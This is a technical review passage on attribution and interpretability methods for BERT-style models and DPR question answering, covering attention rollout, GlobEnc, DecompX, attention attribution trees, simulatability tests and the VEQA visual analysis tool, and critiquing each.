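Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, showed that one can split the result of the first normalisation exactly into one vector per input token, plus a constant. The trick is to divide every contribution by the standard deviation of the whole sum. They then calculated how much of a token's new vector comes from other tokens. In BERT-base, the average depended heavily on what they counted:

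- attention weights alone: 97.1%
- contribution lengths: 85.2%
- weights with rollout's fixed half for the residual connection: 48.6%
- contribution lengths with the actual residual vector: 22.3%
- the same with layer normalisation: 18.8%

A token thus keeps about 81% of its own vector in each layer. Over 12 layers, that would leave about 8% of the original word, close to the 10.7% that Brunner and colleagues measured with derivatives. Rollout assumes that a token keeps half in each layer, which would leave about 0.03%. The comparison is rough, since the two measures differ and information can return to a position through other tokens. A vector can contain a lot of context even if it takes in only a small share from other tokens in each layer, because the part it keeps includes what it took in earlier.

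*GlobEnc* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2022) extended the calculation to the second residual connection and normalisation, and used rollout to combine the layers. It left out the direct effect of the feed-forward network because that network is not linear. Suppose a unit in the network replaces negative numbers with 0 and receives 3 from "villain" and −1 from "guy". Its output is 2, but applying the function to each input separately gives 3 and 0, which add up to 3.

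*DecompX* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2023) solved this by multiplying each contribution by the unit's output divided by its total input. Here that ratio is 2/2 = 1, so "villain" gets a credit of 3 and "guy" gets −1. If the total input were −2, the output and both credits would be 0.

*Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2023) uses integrated gradients for the same step. This gives the same result as DecompX here, because for a function g with g(0) = 0 and a total input s, averaging the gradient along the path from 0 to s gives g(s)/s, which is the ratio in DecompX.

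The feed-forward network can strengthen or weaken what a vector already contains from each token. Kobayashi and colleagues found that it often strengthens links within a word or a fixed expression, and that the residual connections and normalisation around it partly cancel its effect.

DecompX also keeps the direction of each contribution, which rollout discards by reducing the contribution to a single number before combining the layers. DecompX carries the full vectors through every layer and the final classifier, so each token receives a positive or negative share of the score for a particular label. In principle, the same procedure could split a reader's start score for "Sauron" among the words of the question and passage.

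This takes a lot of memory because each token needs one vector for every input token. For 128 tokens and vectors of 768 numbers, that is 12.6 million numbers per layer. A prompt of 4,000 tokens and vectors of 4,096 numbers would need about 66 billion.

### How much the fuller scores improve

Modarressi and colleagues tested GlobEnc by comparing its ranking of the input tokens with a gradient-based one. The table gives the average rank correlation for BERT models trained on two tasks, judging sentiment (SST-2) and deciding whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI). They used rollout to combine the layers in every case.

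| What the score includes | SST-2 | MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | −0.11 | −0.06 |
| Weights and a fixed residual of one half | −0.24 | −0.05 |
| Contribution lengths | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| Lengths and the actual residual | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Lengths, residual and first normalisation | −0.21 | −0.06 |
| GlobEnc, with both normalisations | 0.77 | 0.78 |

Most of the improvement comes from using contribution lengths and the actual residual. Adding only the first normalisation ruins the result, apparently because the second one undoes much of its effect. Including more of the layer in the analysis therefore does not always improve it unless all the parts that offset each other are included.

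Ferrando and colleagues tested each method by deleting the 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens it ranked highest, rather than by comparing it with gradients. They averaged the resulting fall in the probability of the model's original prediction. On SST-2 with BERT, the fall was 0.074 for rollout, 0.174 for GlobEnc, 0.223 for the best gradient method and 0.317 for ALTI. Much of ALTI's advantage came from measuring each contribution by its distance to the output instead of its length. With Euclidean distance used for both measures, this change raised the fall from 0.134 to 0.300.

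The tests of DecompX replaced the top-ranked tokens with a mask token that was used in BERT's training. One of the datasets was QNLI, which is built from question answering data. The task in QNLI is to decide whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. The table shows the average fall in the probability of the predicted label.

| Method | SST-2 | QNLI |
|---|---|---|
| GlobEnc | 0.307 | 0.342 |
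| ALTI | 0.416 | 0.355 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.340 | 0.381 |
| DecompX | 0.627 | 0.453 |

DecompX ranks first on both SST-2, a sentiment task, and QNLI, which is closer to what the reader in a question answering system does. Its lead over the next best method is 0.211 on SST-2 but only 0.072 on QNLI. When Modarressi and colleagues removed components from DecompX on SST-2, removing the classifier had the largest effect, more than removing the feed-forward networks.

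A rival group's test was much less favourable to the earlier methods. In *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*, Mohebbi, Zuidema and colleagues (2023) had BERT fill in a hidden word that must agree with another word in the sentence, as in "The pictures of Martha do not disgust Anne", where "do" has to match "pictures". They blanked out one token at a time and correlated each method's scores with the resulting fall in the probability of the right word. The correlation was −0.10 for attention weights, 0.19 for contribution lengths, −0.01 for GlobEnc and 0.17 for ALTI.

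Their own method, Value Zeroing, reached 0.26. It sets one token's value vector to zero, leaves all attention weights unchanged, and measures how far another token's vector at the end of the layer moves. This measurement covers the whole layer, including the feed-forward network, without splitting anything into parts.

In this test, GlobEnc loses its advantage over plain contribution lengths, and even the best correlation is modest. The studies differ in task, model and standard of comparison, any of which could explain why their results differ. Modarressi and colleagues object that Mohebbi and colleagues' whole-model test relies on rollout and a naive measure. The objection to rollout is fair, but GlobEnc and ALTI also rely on rollout.

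## Attributing an answer to links between tokens

An attention weight measures how much a head used a link, but neither the weight nor the length of the contribution shows how much the answer depended on that link. To estimate this dependence, researchers also use the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with the link's weight.

In this invented example, "Sauron" attends to a comma and to "villain" in the same head.

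| Link from "Sauron" to | Weight | Mean gradient | Weight × gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| comma | 0.30 | 0.1 | 0.03 |
| villain | 0.05 | 2 | 0.10 |

The link to "villain" has more than three times the score of the link to the comma, even though an attention map would show six times as much attention on the comma. The gradient alone isn't enough to judge a link either, since a link with a gradient of 5 and a weight of 0.001 scores only 0.005 because the head put almost no attention on it.

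### Scaling attention up from zero

Hao, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Attention Attribution*, turned this product into a score for every link. For head h in a layer, the scores are

Attr_h(A) = A_h ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∂F(αA)/∂A_h dα

A stands for the attention matrices of all heads in the layer, A_h for the matrix of head h, and F for the output to explain, such as the probability of a label. The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The factor α scales the matrices from zero, where no token in the layer attends to anything, to their actual values. This method applies integrated gradients, which Ramnath and colleagues used on word vectors, to attention weights.

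In practice, a sum over 20 steps replaces the integral:

1. Run the model on the input and store its attention matrices.
2. Multiply the layer's weights by 1/20, compute the output again, and take its gradient with respect to every weight.
3. Repeat this with 2/20, 3/20 and so on up to the full weights, then average the 20 gradients for each link.
4. Multiply each average by the link's actual weight.

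Averaging the gradient helps because the gradient at the actual weight can miss a link that the answer depends on. Suppose the probability of an answer rises linearly from 0 to 1 as a weight rises from 0 to 0.1, then stays at 1. If the actual weight is 0.4, the gradient at that weight is 0, even though removing the link would reduce the answer's probability to 0. Between weights of 0 and 0.4, the gradient is 10 for the first quarter of the range and 0 for the rest. The mean is therefore 2.5, and the score is 0.4 × 2.5 = 1.

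With fine enough steps, the scores of all links in the layer add up to F(A) − F(0), the difference between the normal output and the output without any attention in that layer. A link with a score of 0.10 therefore contributes 0.10 to this difference in probability. A negative score means that the link makes the output less likely.

One weakness of the path is that it runs through states the network never reaches on its own. Halfway along, each row of the matrix sums to 0.5, whereas softmax always produces rows that sum to 1. Some of the gradients therefore describe how the model responds to inputs unlike anything in its training.

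Hao and colleagues compared the attention weights and attribution scores of one BERT head on a pair of sentences that the model had classified as contradictory. The attention matrix was dense, with large weights on [SEP]. The attribution matrix was mostly empty. Its highest scores were for links between "don't" in the first sentence and "I know" in the second, and [SEP] received very little attribution. This low attribution is consistent with the short vectors that Kobayashi and colleagues measured for [SEP]. Computing the attribution scores for an input of 128 tokens took about one second on a GPU.

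The score depends on F, so the same matrices can produce a different explanation for each choice of F. In DPR's reader, the gradient of P_selected would show which links led to the choice of passage, and the gradient of P_start would show which links led to the start of the answer. Tracing a whole system requires a separate target F for each decision, including the retriever's.

### Pruning tests on classification tasks

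To test the scores, Hao and colleagues removed heads from BERT-base and measured how much accuracy fell. They used four classification datasets: SST-2 (sentiment), MNLI and RTE (whether one sentence follows from another), and MRPC (whether two sentences mean the same).

The researchers removed heads from every layer in order of attribution score, then repeated the test using average attention weight. Attribution separated important from unimportant heads much better than attention weight did. Accuracy collapsed when they removed the two heads with the highest attribution scores from the 12 in each layer, while keeping only those two kept it at nearly 97%.

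That last figure is suspiciously good, since the full model's accuracy does not exceed 92.8% on any class in the four datasets. This is probably because Hao and colleagues computed the scores for the correct label, so the choice of heads already contained information about the right answer, which a model in use would not have.

A second test is less open to this objection. Hao and colleagues scored each head once, by averaging its highest link score over 200 held-out examples, and then removed the lowest-scoring heads from the whole network. With 10% of the heads left, accuracy on MNLI was about 60%, compared with about 40% for an earlier method based on a Taylor expansion. MNLI has three classes, so guessing would be right roughly a third of the time. Across the datasets, they describe the two methods as competitive. The earlier method also multiplies attention by a gradient, but only at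 the actual weights, so integrating along the path from zero may add little for ranking heads alone.

The important heads were much the same for MNLI, RTE and MRPC, which all compare two sentences, but different for sentiment classification. A list of important heads from a sentiment classifier would therefore be a poor guide to which heads matter in a question answering model.

These tests evaluate heads rather than the links that the method scores. For evidence about links, Hao and colleagues took the word pairs with the highest link scores in 3,000 examples and inserted those words into other inputs. Adding "with" and "math" to the second sentence lowered BERT's accuracy on MNLI's entailment class from 82.9% to 0.8%. They conclude that the model relies too much on a few word patterns. But a sentence that followed from the first one may no longer follow once it mentions math, so some of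 the changed predictions could be reasonable. On SST-2, the strongest insertion lowered accuracy on positive sentences from 92.8% to 55.0%. That drop is harder to explain as a reasonable response to the inserted words, because they excluded words with obvious emotional content.

### Building a tree from the scores

A 12-layer model has thousands of link scores even after adding up the heads. To show how information moves through the layers, Hao and colleagues select a few links and join them into an attribution tree. Ideally, the tree would maximize the total score of its links minus a penalty for each link. Searching every combination would take too long, so they use a greedy procedure:

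1. Add up each link's score over the heads in its layer.
2. In every layer below the last, keep only links that score more than 40% of that layer's highest score.
3. Choose as the root the token whose links to other tokens have the highest total score over all layers.
4. Go down layer by layer, from the second-last to the first. If a token in the tree has a kept link to a token outside it, add that link and that token.
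5. Connect every token in the tree to [CLS], whose final vector the classifier uses.

The threshold for the last layer is 0, because almost all links from [CLS] there have positive scores.

Suppose we want to explain why a small four-layer reader selected the passage about Sala Baker. The scores below are invented, and each arrow points from a token to one it attends to.

| Layer | Link | Score | Share of layer's highest | Result |
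|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Sauron → villain | 0.50 | 100% | added |
| 3 | Sauron → Lord | 0.15 | 30% | below threshold |
| 2 | villain → guy | 0.40 | 100% | added |
| 2 | Sauron → Lord | 0.18 | 45% | added |
| 1 | guy → bad | 0.20 | 100% | added |
| 1 | Lord → guy | 0.10 | 50% | "guy" already in tree |

"Sauron" is the root because its three links add up to 0.83. The finished tree has one branch from "Sauron" through "villain" and "guy" to "bad", and another from "Sauron" to "Lord".

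The tree is easy to read because the procedure discards a lot of information. Each token can enter only once, so the second route from "guy" to "Sauron", through "Lord", is missing even though both of its links passed the threshold. Modest links can also disappear, even though many of them together may matter, as they did in the readers of Cui and colleagues. The tree also leaves out negative links and links from a token to itself. Adding up the heads hides cases where one head raises the answer's probability and another lowers it.

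The threshold is relative to each layer, which can favor layers with weak links. In the example, a link with a score of 0.10 passes in layer 1 while one with 0.15 fails in layer 3. A more serious error is that the published pseudocode can draw a path that information could not have taken. It adds tokens immediately, so it can attach a second link from the same layer to a token it has just added. But two links in the same layer can't pass information on in sequence, because every head uses the vectors as they were before that layer.

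In the tree for an MNLI pair that BERT correctly judged as entailment, information mostly flowed within each sentence first. It then passed from "add something extra" in one sentence to "supplement" in the other, and finally to [CLS]. Across many MNLI examples, the selected links were mostly short in the first two layers and in layers 6 to 8, and longer in the top three. Hao and colleagues infer that the model encodes each sentence locally before it matches the two. Van Aken and colleagues found a similar order in question answering models, where question tokens join the relevant sentence in later layers.

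### One layer at a time

Ye, Nair and Durrett (2021), in *Connecting Attributions and QA Model Behavior on Realistic Counterfactuals*, applied attention attribution to readers but objected that the method, as they describe it, scales the attention in all layers at once. Integrated gradients usually assumes inputs that can vary independently, such as the pixels of an image. Attention weights in higher layers depend on what happens in lower ones, so setting the weights in all layers by hand may distort the gradients for the lower links.

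Hao and colleagues wrote out their formula for a single layer, so the objection concerns the method as Ye and colleagues understood and ran it. Their alternative scales the attention in layer i only, and lets the model compute all other attention as usual:

Attr(A_i) = A_i ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∂F_i(αA_i)/∂A_i dα

F_i is the output when only layer i changes. If "villain" stopped attending to "bad guy" in layer 3, for example, "Sauron" might attend less to "villain" in layer 8. The layer-wise version includes that effect, but scaling every layer at once misses it because that fixes the layer 8 weights in advance.

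The two versions also divide credit differently. Suppose an output of 0.4 is the product of a weight of 0.8 in one layer and a weight of 0.5 in the next. Scaling both weights together gives each link a score of 0.2. Scaling one at a time gives each link 0.4, because removing either one would reduce the output to 0. For a path of 12 such links, scaling them all together would give each link only a twelfth of the output, so links on long paths look less important than links on short ones.

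Layer-wise scores have the opposite problem. They count the same effect once in every layer it passes through, so their sum can exceed the total change in the output. Ye and colleagues nevertheless add up the scores over all heads and layers to get one number for each pair of tokens. The result shows which pairs mattered, but not the order in which information passed between them. The layer-wise version also needs more gradient calculations. With 12 layers and 20 steps, it needs 240 instead of 20.

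### Predicting the effect of an edit

Ye and colleagues tested whether explanations help predict what a question answering model will do when the text is edited. This is a form of simulatability, the degree to which an explanation helps someone predict a model's behaviour. The edits are meant to keep the text realistic, unlike the deletions in an erasure test.

In one example from Ye and colleagues, the question is whether two films are both documentaries. The reader correctly answered "yes", and two methods that score single tokens highlighted the word "documentary" in both descriptions. The reader still answered "yes" when Ye and colleagues replaced either word, or both, with "romance", which suggests that it had not compared them. The layer-wise link scores had given little importance to the links with "documentary", so they predicted this behaviour better, although the explanation they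 gave looked less plausible.

For each original question, the test has three steps:

1. Run the reader on edited versions and record whether its answer changes.
2. Use the explanation of the original version alone to compute one number, f, for the importance of certain words.
3. Predict from whether f is above a threshold how the reader behaved on the edited versions.

Ye and colleagues used RoBERTa, a model closely related to BERT, and built three sets of questions. For methods that score single tokens, importance is the sum of the relevant tokens' scores; for methods that score pairs, it is the sum of the scores of all pairs that include a relevant token.

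- **Yes/no questions.** The 50 questions from HotpotQA compare a property of two things, such as whether the astronauts Ulrich Walter and Léopold Eyharts are both from Germany. The edits swap the property words, here "French" and "German", to give four versions including the original. The number f is the importance of these words, and a high value predicts that the answer will change.
- **Bridge questions.** Another 50 HotpotQA questions need two facts, such as the seating capacity of the arena where the Lewiston Maineiacs played. The edits add a sentence that answers only the main part of the question, for example one about the capacity of an arena in Munich. Here f is the share of the question's importance that belongs to its main part. A high share predicts that the added sentence will fool the reader.
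- **Adversarial SQuAD.** For 276 questions, an existing dataset supplies misleading sentences to add to the passage. Here f is the importance of the names and numbers in the question, such as "Florida", "Super Bowl" and "50". A high value predicts that the reader will resist every attack.

The table gives the percentage of questions for which the prediction was right. LIME and SHAP estimate a token's importance by changing the input many times and fitting a linear model to the outputs. DiffMask learns which tokens a model does not need to make its prediction. Archipelago scores pairs of tokens by masking most of the rest of the text.

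| Basis of the prediction | Yes/no | Bridge | Adversarial SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the more common outcome | 52.0 | 56.0 | 52.1 |
| Reader's confidence | 64.0 | 66.0 | 58.3 |
| LIME (tokens) | 72.0 | 74.0 | 67.7 |
| SHAP (tokens) | 72.0 | 76.0 | 65.9 |
| Integrated gradients (tokens) | 72.0 | 72.0 | 61.6 |
| DiffMask (tokens) | 66.0 | 68.0 | 57.6 |
| Archipelago (pairs) | 56.0 | 62.0 | 58.6 |
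| Attention attribution, all layers at once | 66.0 | 72.0 | 69.4 |
| Attention attribution, layer by layer | 84.0 | 78.0 | 70.0 |

The layer-wise version has the highest accuracy on all three sets, but the size of its lead varies. On the 50 yes/no questions, it was right 42 times and the best token methods 36 times. On the 50 bridge questions, it was right 39 times and SHAP 38 times. On the 276 adversarial SQuAD questions, it was right about six more times than LIME and about two more times than the original version.

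The accuracies are also too high in absolute terms, because Ye and colleagues chose each method's threshold to give the best accuracy on the same questions they used to measure it. On yes/no questions, for example, the reader's confidence had an AUC of 49.8. AUC needs no threshold, and it is 50 for a score with no predictive value. But with the best threshold, the reader's confidence reached an accuracy of 64%, 12 points better than always predicting the more common outcome.

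The AUC values are therefore a better basis for comparison. The layer-wise version scored higher than the best token method on yes/no questions (87.9 against 75.2), bridge questions (81.7 against 77.9) and adversarial SQuAD (72.1 against 68.3). The original attention attribution did slightly better still on adversarial SQuAD, at 72.5.

In Ye and colleagues' significance tests, the layer-wise version beats every other method on yes/no questions. On bridge questions, it has no significant lead over SHAP, integrated gradients or the original version. On adversarial SQuAD, its lead is significant over all the token methods but not over the original version. The gain is large only on yes/no questions, which are also the only ones where scaling one layer at a time clearly helps.

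Ye and colleagues conclude that scores for pairs suit reading comprehension better than scores for tokens, because a reader has to relate the question to the passage. Their results support this only for attention-based scores. Archipelago also scores pairs, but it did worse than LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients on every set. The test also reduces all the pair scores to one number, so it doesn't check whether the individual pairs are right.

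No method could predict how reordering the paragraphs would affect the reader's answer, although reordering often changed it. Ye and colleagues suspect that the reader had learned to expect the answer in certain positions, such as the first paragraph. This is a serious gap for a system with a retriever, because the retriever or re-ranker decides the order. An explanation could identify the right words in a passage without showing that the answer would change if that passage came third.

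### Similar tests on language models

Recent papers that apply this kind of test to language models mostly leave out attention. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 1,204 pairs of SQuAD 2.0 questions, with both questions in a pair about the same passage. A fourth language model, the judge, received the answer to the first question, with or without an explanation of that answer, and predicted the answer to the second.

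Explanations that named the most influential sentence raised the judge's exact-match score by 9.9 to 16.9 points, while those that named the most influential words changed it by −1.1 to 0.6 points. The step-by-step reasoning that the models wrote before answering raised the score most, by 18.4 to 24.0 points.

Hong and Roth found the influential words and sentences by changing the input. They left out methods based on gradients or attention because these have no standard versions for generative models, and because it is still debated whether attention is a faithful explanation. The poor results for single words therefore do not apply to links, although they suggest that a judge needs more context than a highlighted word provides.

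A language model used as the judge may also answer the question itself instead of using the explanation. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, found signs of this in text classification. They balanced their test cases so that a judge that always gave the correct label would match the tested model half the time. On several datasets, judges with no explanations or examples matched the model more than 70% of the time, so they must have shared at least 40% of its errors. Explanations usually added little. The study covers attributions based on gradients and on changes to the input, but not on attention.

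Hong and Roth's data show a related effect. Reasoning written by Llama 3 raised the judge's score by 24.0 points when the judge predicted Llama's own answers, and by 18.2 points on average when it predicted the other two models' answers. Most of what helped the judge was apparently information about the passage rather than about the particular model. Ye and colleagues' test avoids this problem because it only applies a threshold to one number, which can't answer a question, but people have to decide in advance which words to count.

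Other studies test explanations that models write in ordinary language. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) used both people and language models to predict model behavior. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), explanations from two models without special training did not help five judges. Training the models to explain themselves helped the weaker judges but misled the stronger ones, because the new explanations were specific and often wrong.

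A translation study by Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026), *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*, does include attention. They fed importance scores from a trained model into the attention of a smaller student model and measured how well the student then translated. Raw attention was among the three methods that helped most, and integrated gradients helped less. But the design favors attention, because the student receives the scores in its own attention mechanism. They also found that scores helped the student more when a transformer could reproduce them easily, and attention scores were the easiest to reproduce. Attention's advantage may therefore come more from the format of its scores than from their faithfulness to the trained model.

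In an erasure test on question answering, gradients also did not always improve on attention. In *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) replaced the vectors of passage tokens with zeros in Llama-3.1-8B and measured the probability of the correct next token on SQuAD 2.0. The score in the table is high if the answer stays probable when only the top-ranked tokens are kept and becomes improbable when only those tokens are removed.

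| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Layer-wise Target Propagation | 74.8 |
| Mean attention from the last token | 72.4 |
| Integrated gradients | 61.6 |
| Attention rollout | 28.9 |
| Input × gradient | 29.2 |
| Random order | 1.8 |
| Gradient alone | −3.3 |

Mean attention did almost as well as the method Jantsch and colleagues propose, which traces the answer back through the network. The gradient methods in this comparison all apply to token vectors. None multiplies an attention weight by its own gradient, as attention attribution does, so the result is not direct evidence against attention attribution. But a method that scores links between tokens has to beat mean attention to justify its extra computation.

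*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) presents AT2, an alternative to gradients that needs less computation. AT2 treats the attention weights of different heads as features and learns how to combine them to predict the effect of removing parts of the input. It performs about as well as methods that need far more computation. Ye and colleagues' test doesn't show whether such learned combinations would also predict the effect of realistic edits, because it predates AT2 and used only one type of reader.

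## One question followed through retriever, re-ranker and reader

An answer from DPR depends on several outputs, so tracing it requires link scores for each one. VEQA, a visual tool, computes these scores for every module and shows them side by side. Shao and colleagues presented it at the visualisation conference IEEE VIS in October 2023 and ran it on DPR with the 3,610 test questions of Natural Questions and the top 20 passages for each question.

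Six language-processing researchers (E1 to E6) took part in the study. E1 is a co-author who helped design the system over about four months. The other five were outside researchers.

### Four trees for one answer

VEQA treats DPR as four pairs of a module and a task, and builds an attribution tree for each.

| Module | Task | Links the tree can contain |
|---|---|---|
| Question encoder | encode the question | within the question |
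| Passage encoder | encode the passage | within the passage and its title |
| Reader, as re-ranker | choose the passage | within and between question and passage |
| Reader, as span extractor | choose the answer span | within and between question and passage |

The re-ranker and the span extractor share one set of attention matrices, so their trees differ only because the gradients come from different outputs. The two encoders' trees appear one above the other, with no links between them.

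For each pair, the calculation has four steps:

1. Score every input token with integrated gradients, in 50 steps from a baseline that repeats the vector of [MASK], BERT's marker for a hidden word.
2. Score every attention link with a related method, layer conductance.
3. Combine the heads of each layer with the L2 norm, which squares a link's scores, adds them up and takes the square root.
4. Join the strongest links into a tree with the greedy procedure of Hao and colleagues. Users set the threshold with a slider.

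Layer conductance moves the input from the baseline to the real text and records how each attention weight changes on the way. If a_k is a link's weight at step k and F is the output to explain, the link's score is

Σ_k (∂F/∂a at step k) · (a_k − a_{k−1})

Shao and colleagues cite Ye and colleagues' tests as a reason for using link scores, but those tests evaluated a different calculation, which scales the attention weights up from zero. VEQA uses layer conductance, and the two methods can give very different scores. Suppose a head gives the previous token a weight of 0.30 whatever the words are, and the gradient is 2 throughout. Scaling the weight from zero gives the link a score of 0.30 × 2 = 0.60. Layer conductance gives it 0, because the weight stays at 0.30 at every step. Ye and colleagues' results therefore don't show that VEQA's link scores are reliable.

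Another problem is that the L2 norm removes the sign of each score. If a link scores 0.3 in one head and −0.3 in another, Hao and colleagues' sum is 0, while the L2 norm is 0.42. VEQA's trees can therefore show that a link had a strong effect, but not whether it raised or lowered the output.

It is also unclear what the scores explain for the two encoders. Computing a gradient requires a single number as the target, but each encoder outputs a vector of 768 numbers. Shao and colleagues define the target as the module's final output and do not specify how they reduce the vector to one number. If they used its inner product with the other encoder's vector, the scores relate to the match between this question and this passage. If they used something like the sum of its entries, a passage would get the same scores for every question, so the scores could not explain why it matched this one.

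### "Who played in the first fifty shades of grey"

VEQA's overview groups questions by their first two words and colours each layer by its importance. A layer's importance is its highest link score, averaged over the questions. E4 noticed that for questions starting with "who played" or "who plays", the retriever did poorly but the final answers were good. Layer 4 of the re-ranker also stood out for these questions. E4 guessed that the re-ranker was correcting the retriever's order, and opened one of the questions to check.

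The question was "who played in the first fifty shades of grey". Its retrieval accuracy was listed as 0.1, which apparently means only a tenth of the passages contained the answer. The system still answered correctly. Two passages show how the order changed.

| | Irrelevant passage with "grey" in the title | Passage titled "Fifty Shades of Grey (film)" |
|---|---|---|
| Rank after retrieval | 2 | 3 |
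| Rank after re-ranking | 7 | 1 |
| Joined the re-ranker's tree in layer 4 | every "grey" in the passage, and "critics" | "film" in the title, and "#rma", a piece of the answer |

"Grey" had a high saliency score in the question encoder, so E4 suspected that the irrelevant passage ranked high because of that one word. In the film passage, the highest-scoring token apart from [SEP] was "film". E4 concluded that "played" had steered the retriever towards a film rather than a novel, and that dense retrieval therefore does more than match keywords.

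That conclusion is weak because the passage encoder never receives the word "played", and "film" would be distinctive in that title for any question. The retriever also ranked the film passage below an irrelevant one that shared "grey" with the question, which fits keyword matching better. A direct test would replace "played" with "wrote" and check whether the film passage falls in the ranking relative to passages about the novel.

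E4 explained the re-ranker's correction by the words that joined the trees in layer 4. In the irrelevant passage, "grey" and "critics" supposedly confirmed that the passage was irrelevant. In the film passage, "film" and "#rma" supposedly showed that the re-ranker had found a possible answer. E4 therefore treated the same kind of event as evidence against one passage and for the other. The trees can't support that distinction because the L2 norm removes the signs. The ranks 3 and 1 were observed, but the role of layer 4 is a hypothesis, which one could test by neutralising those links and checking whether the film passage still comes first.

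### Where the modules seem to do their work

E1 had earlier drawn more general conclusions from a number of randomly chosen questions. The retriever relied on words that the question and the title shared. In one failed search, "dragon" and "super" dominated, while "episode" and "113", which would have narrowed the search, had little influence. The re-ranker gave more importance to words outside the main names, such as "episode", and to [SEP] and full stops. The span extractor relied on the first word of the question, such as "when", and on words close to the answer.

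E1 took the separators and full stops as a sign that the re-ranker considers the overall structure of the text. A simpler explanation is the choice of baseline. If it consists entirely of [MASK] vectors, the separators are missing at the start of the calculation, so they get credit for everything that depends on their presence. In *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations*, Randl, Rocchietti and colleagues (2026) keep the special tokens in the baseline and replace only the others, so [SEP] scores zero by construction.

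The strongest links for choosing a passage were in the low layers, and those for extracting the answer were in the middle and high ones. The result for answer extraction fits what van Aken and colleagues found without using attention, that the answer separates from the rest of the passage in the layers near the end. For passage choice, however, Vast and colleagues found that in other re-rankers, [CLS] collects its information about relevance only in the last few layers. DPR's reader also scores passages from its final [CLS] vector, so the low layers can't be where the choice is completed, though they may be where question and passage words first match. VEQA's measure of layer importance can't show whether this is so, since it uses only the single strongest link per layer.

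Many layers in the two encoders had little effect by this measure. E1 suggested compressing the model, but nobody removed those layers to see whether retrieval got worse.

### Titles and harder negatives

Karpukhin and colleagues put the title of its Wikipedia article in front of each passage. This helps because a 100-word block from the middle of an article may not name the article's subject. It also gives the retriever a shortcut, since the title is often the name in the question.

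How useful the shortcut is depends on the negatives, the wrong passages that the retriever learns to score low during training. If the question is about a film and the negative is a random passage about a river, the retriever can reject it by its title alone. A negative from the same article as the correct passage has the same title, so the retriever can only tell them apart by their text.

E6 compared two public versions of DPR that differ in this respect. The first had learned from wrong passages that BM25 ranked highly, along with passages belonging to other questions. The second had also learned from wrong passages that the first version itself ranked highly. The share of questions with an answer in the top 20 passages rose from 80.1% to 81.3%, or by about 43 of the 3,610 questions. (Both figures are above the 78.4% in the original DPR paper. *Phrase Retrieval Learns Passage Retrieval,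 Too* (2021) also found the public versions slightly better than the published results.)

E6 picked ten questions on which the second version succeeded and the first did much worse. The important words were spread more widely over the passages in the second version. Shao and colleagues then checked this by calculating what share of the passage words with a saliency above a threshold were title words. The share was lower in the second version, where about half of the words with a saliency above 0.05 came from the body of the passage.

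This is the best-supported finding in the study. It relies on token saliency and a count rather than attention matrices, whereas the accounts of what single layers do rely on experts reading trees. E6 did not open the trees for this comparison, because VEQA would have required switching between the models for every question.

The count also shows how much the system still relies on titles. A three-word title in front of 100 words of text makes up about 3% of the passage. If half of the most important words still come from such titles, a title word is about 33 times as likely to be among them as a body word.

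The saliency scores might be more accurate with another baseline. Randl and colleagues compared four baselines on 200 questions by masking the highest-scoring passage words first, then the lowest-scoring first, and measuring the area between the two curves. A larger area means the scores are more faithful. For DRAGON, a dual encoder built on BERT-base like DPR's, the [MASK] baseline reached 0.46 and a baseline of unknown-word tokens reached 0.50. For Arctic Embed 2, a larger retriever, the values were 0.61 and 0.73, and [MASK] was the worst of the four. An attention-based score, which combines attention weights with their gradients, matched integrated gradients with the unknown-word baseline on DRAGON at 0.50 but was lower on Arctic Embed 2, at 0.64.

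Evidence from outside DPR supports the idea that retrievers can use titles as a shortcut. *DuReader_retrieval* (2022), a Chinese search benchmark, removed all document titles because they overlapped so much with the questions that a retriever could have scored well on titles alone. *DAPR* (2023), however, found that adding titles made retrieval worse on a genomics dataset, where titles average 22 tokens and contain many terms that occur in neither the question nor the passage. Titles apparently help when they repeat the words of the question.

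None of this shows that relying less on titles caused the 1.2-point gain, because harder negatives may have improved the retriever in other ways. A more direct test would be to remove the titles from the index and compare how much each version's score drops.

### Lost links and untested proposals

Shao and colleagues point out that the greedy procedure can drop important links because it starts at the top layer and adds each word only once. If two words are linked in layers 9 and 3, the tree shows only the link in layer 9, even when the one in layer 3 has a much higher score. The procedure therefore favours links in higher layers, which matters for claims such as "the re-ranker does its work in the low layers".

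They also admit that the relation between link scores and token vector scores is not well understood. VEQA shows both in the same tree, with link scores as line width and token vector scores as node size, and E1 noticed that the largest node was sometimes not at the top.

The experts suggested several improvements, including limiting attention to titles during training and designing models for particular question types. Shao and colleagues tested none of them, because training DPR takes dozens of high-performance GPUs. So nobody knows whether the explanations lead to better models, one of the system's two aims.

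The experts' feedback was mostly positive. They needed 20 to 50 minutes to learn the system. Two weeks later, the tree view confused the two who had no background in open-domain question answering. E6 said the visualisation increased his confidence in the system's interpretation. Jacovi and Goldberg would consider that evidence of plausibility rather than faithfulness.

Computing the scores for 72,200 pairs of question and passage took about 20 hours on four GPUs, or about four seconds of GPU time per pair and 80 seconds per question. VEQA therefore works from stored results, and users can't edit a question or switch off a head to see what happens, although the "fifty shades" case calls for those tests.

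### What a generative reader would change

Shao and colleagues write that VEQA could be "effortlessly applied" to generative models that use attention. The formulas would still work, but much of the design would have to change.

DPR's reader makes two choices per passage, so two trees cover them. A generative reader would need a set of link scores for every token it writes, or 30 sets for a 30-token answer. It also has no selection probability, so the choice of passage would have no tree unless the system has a separate re-ranker. Without one, that choice would have to be inferred, for example by removing passages one at a time.

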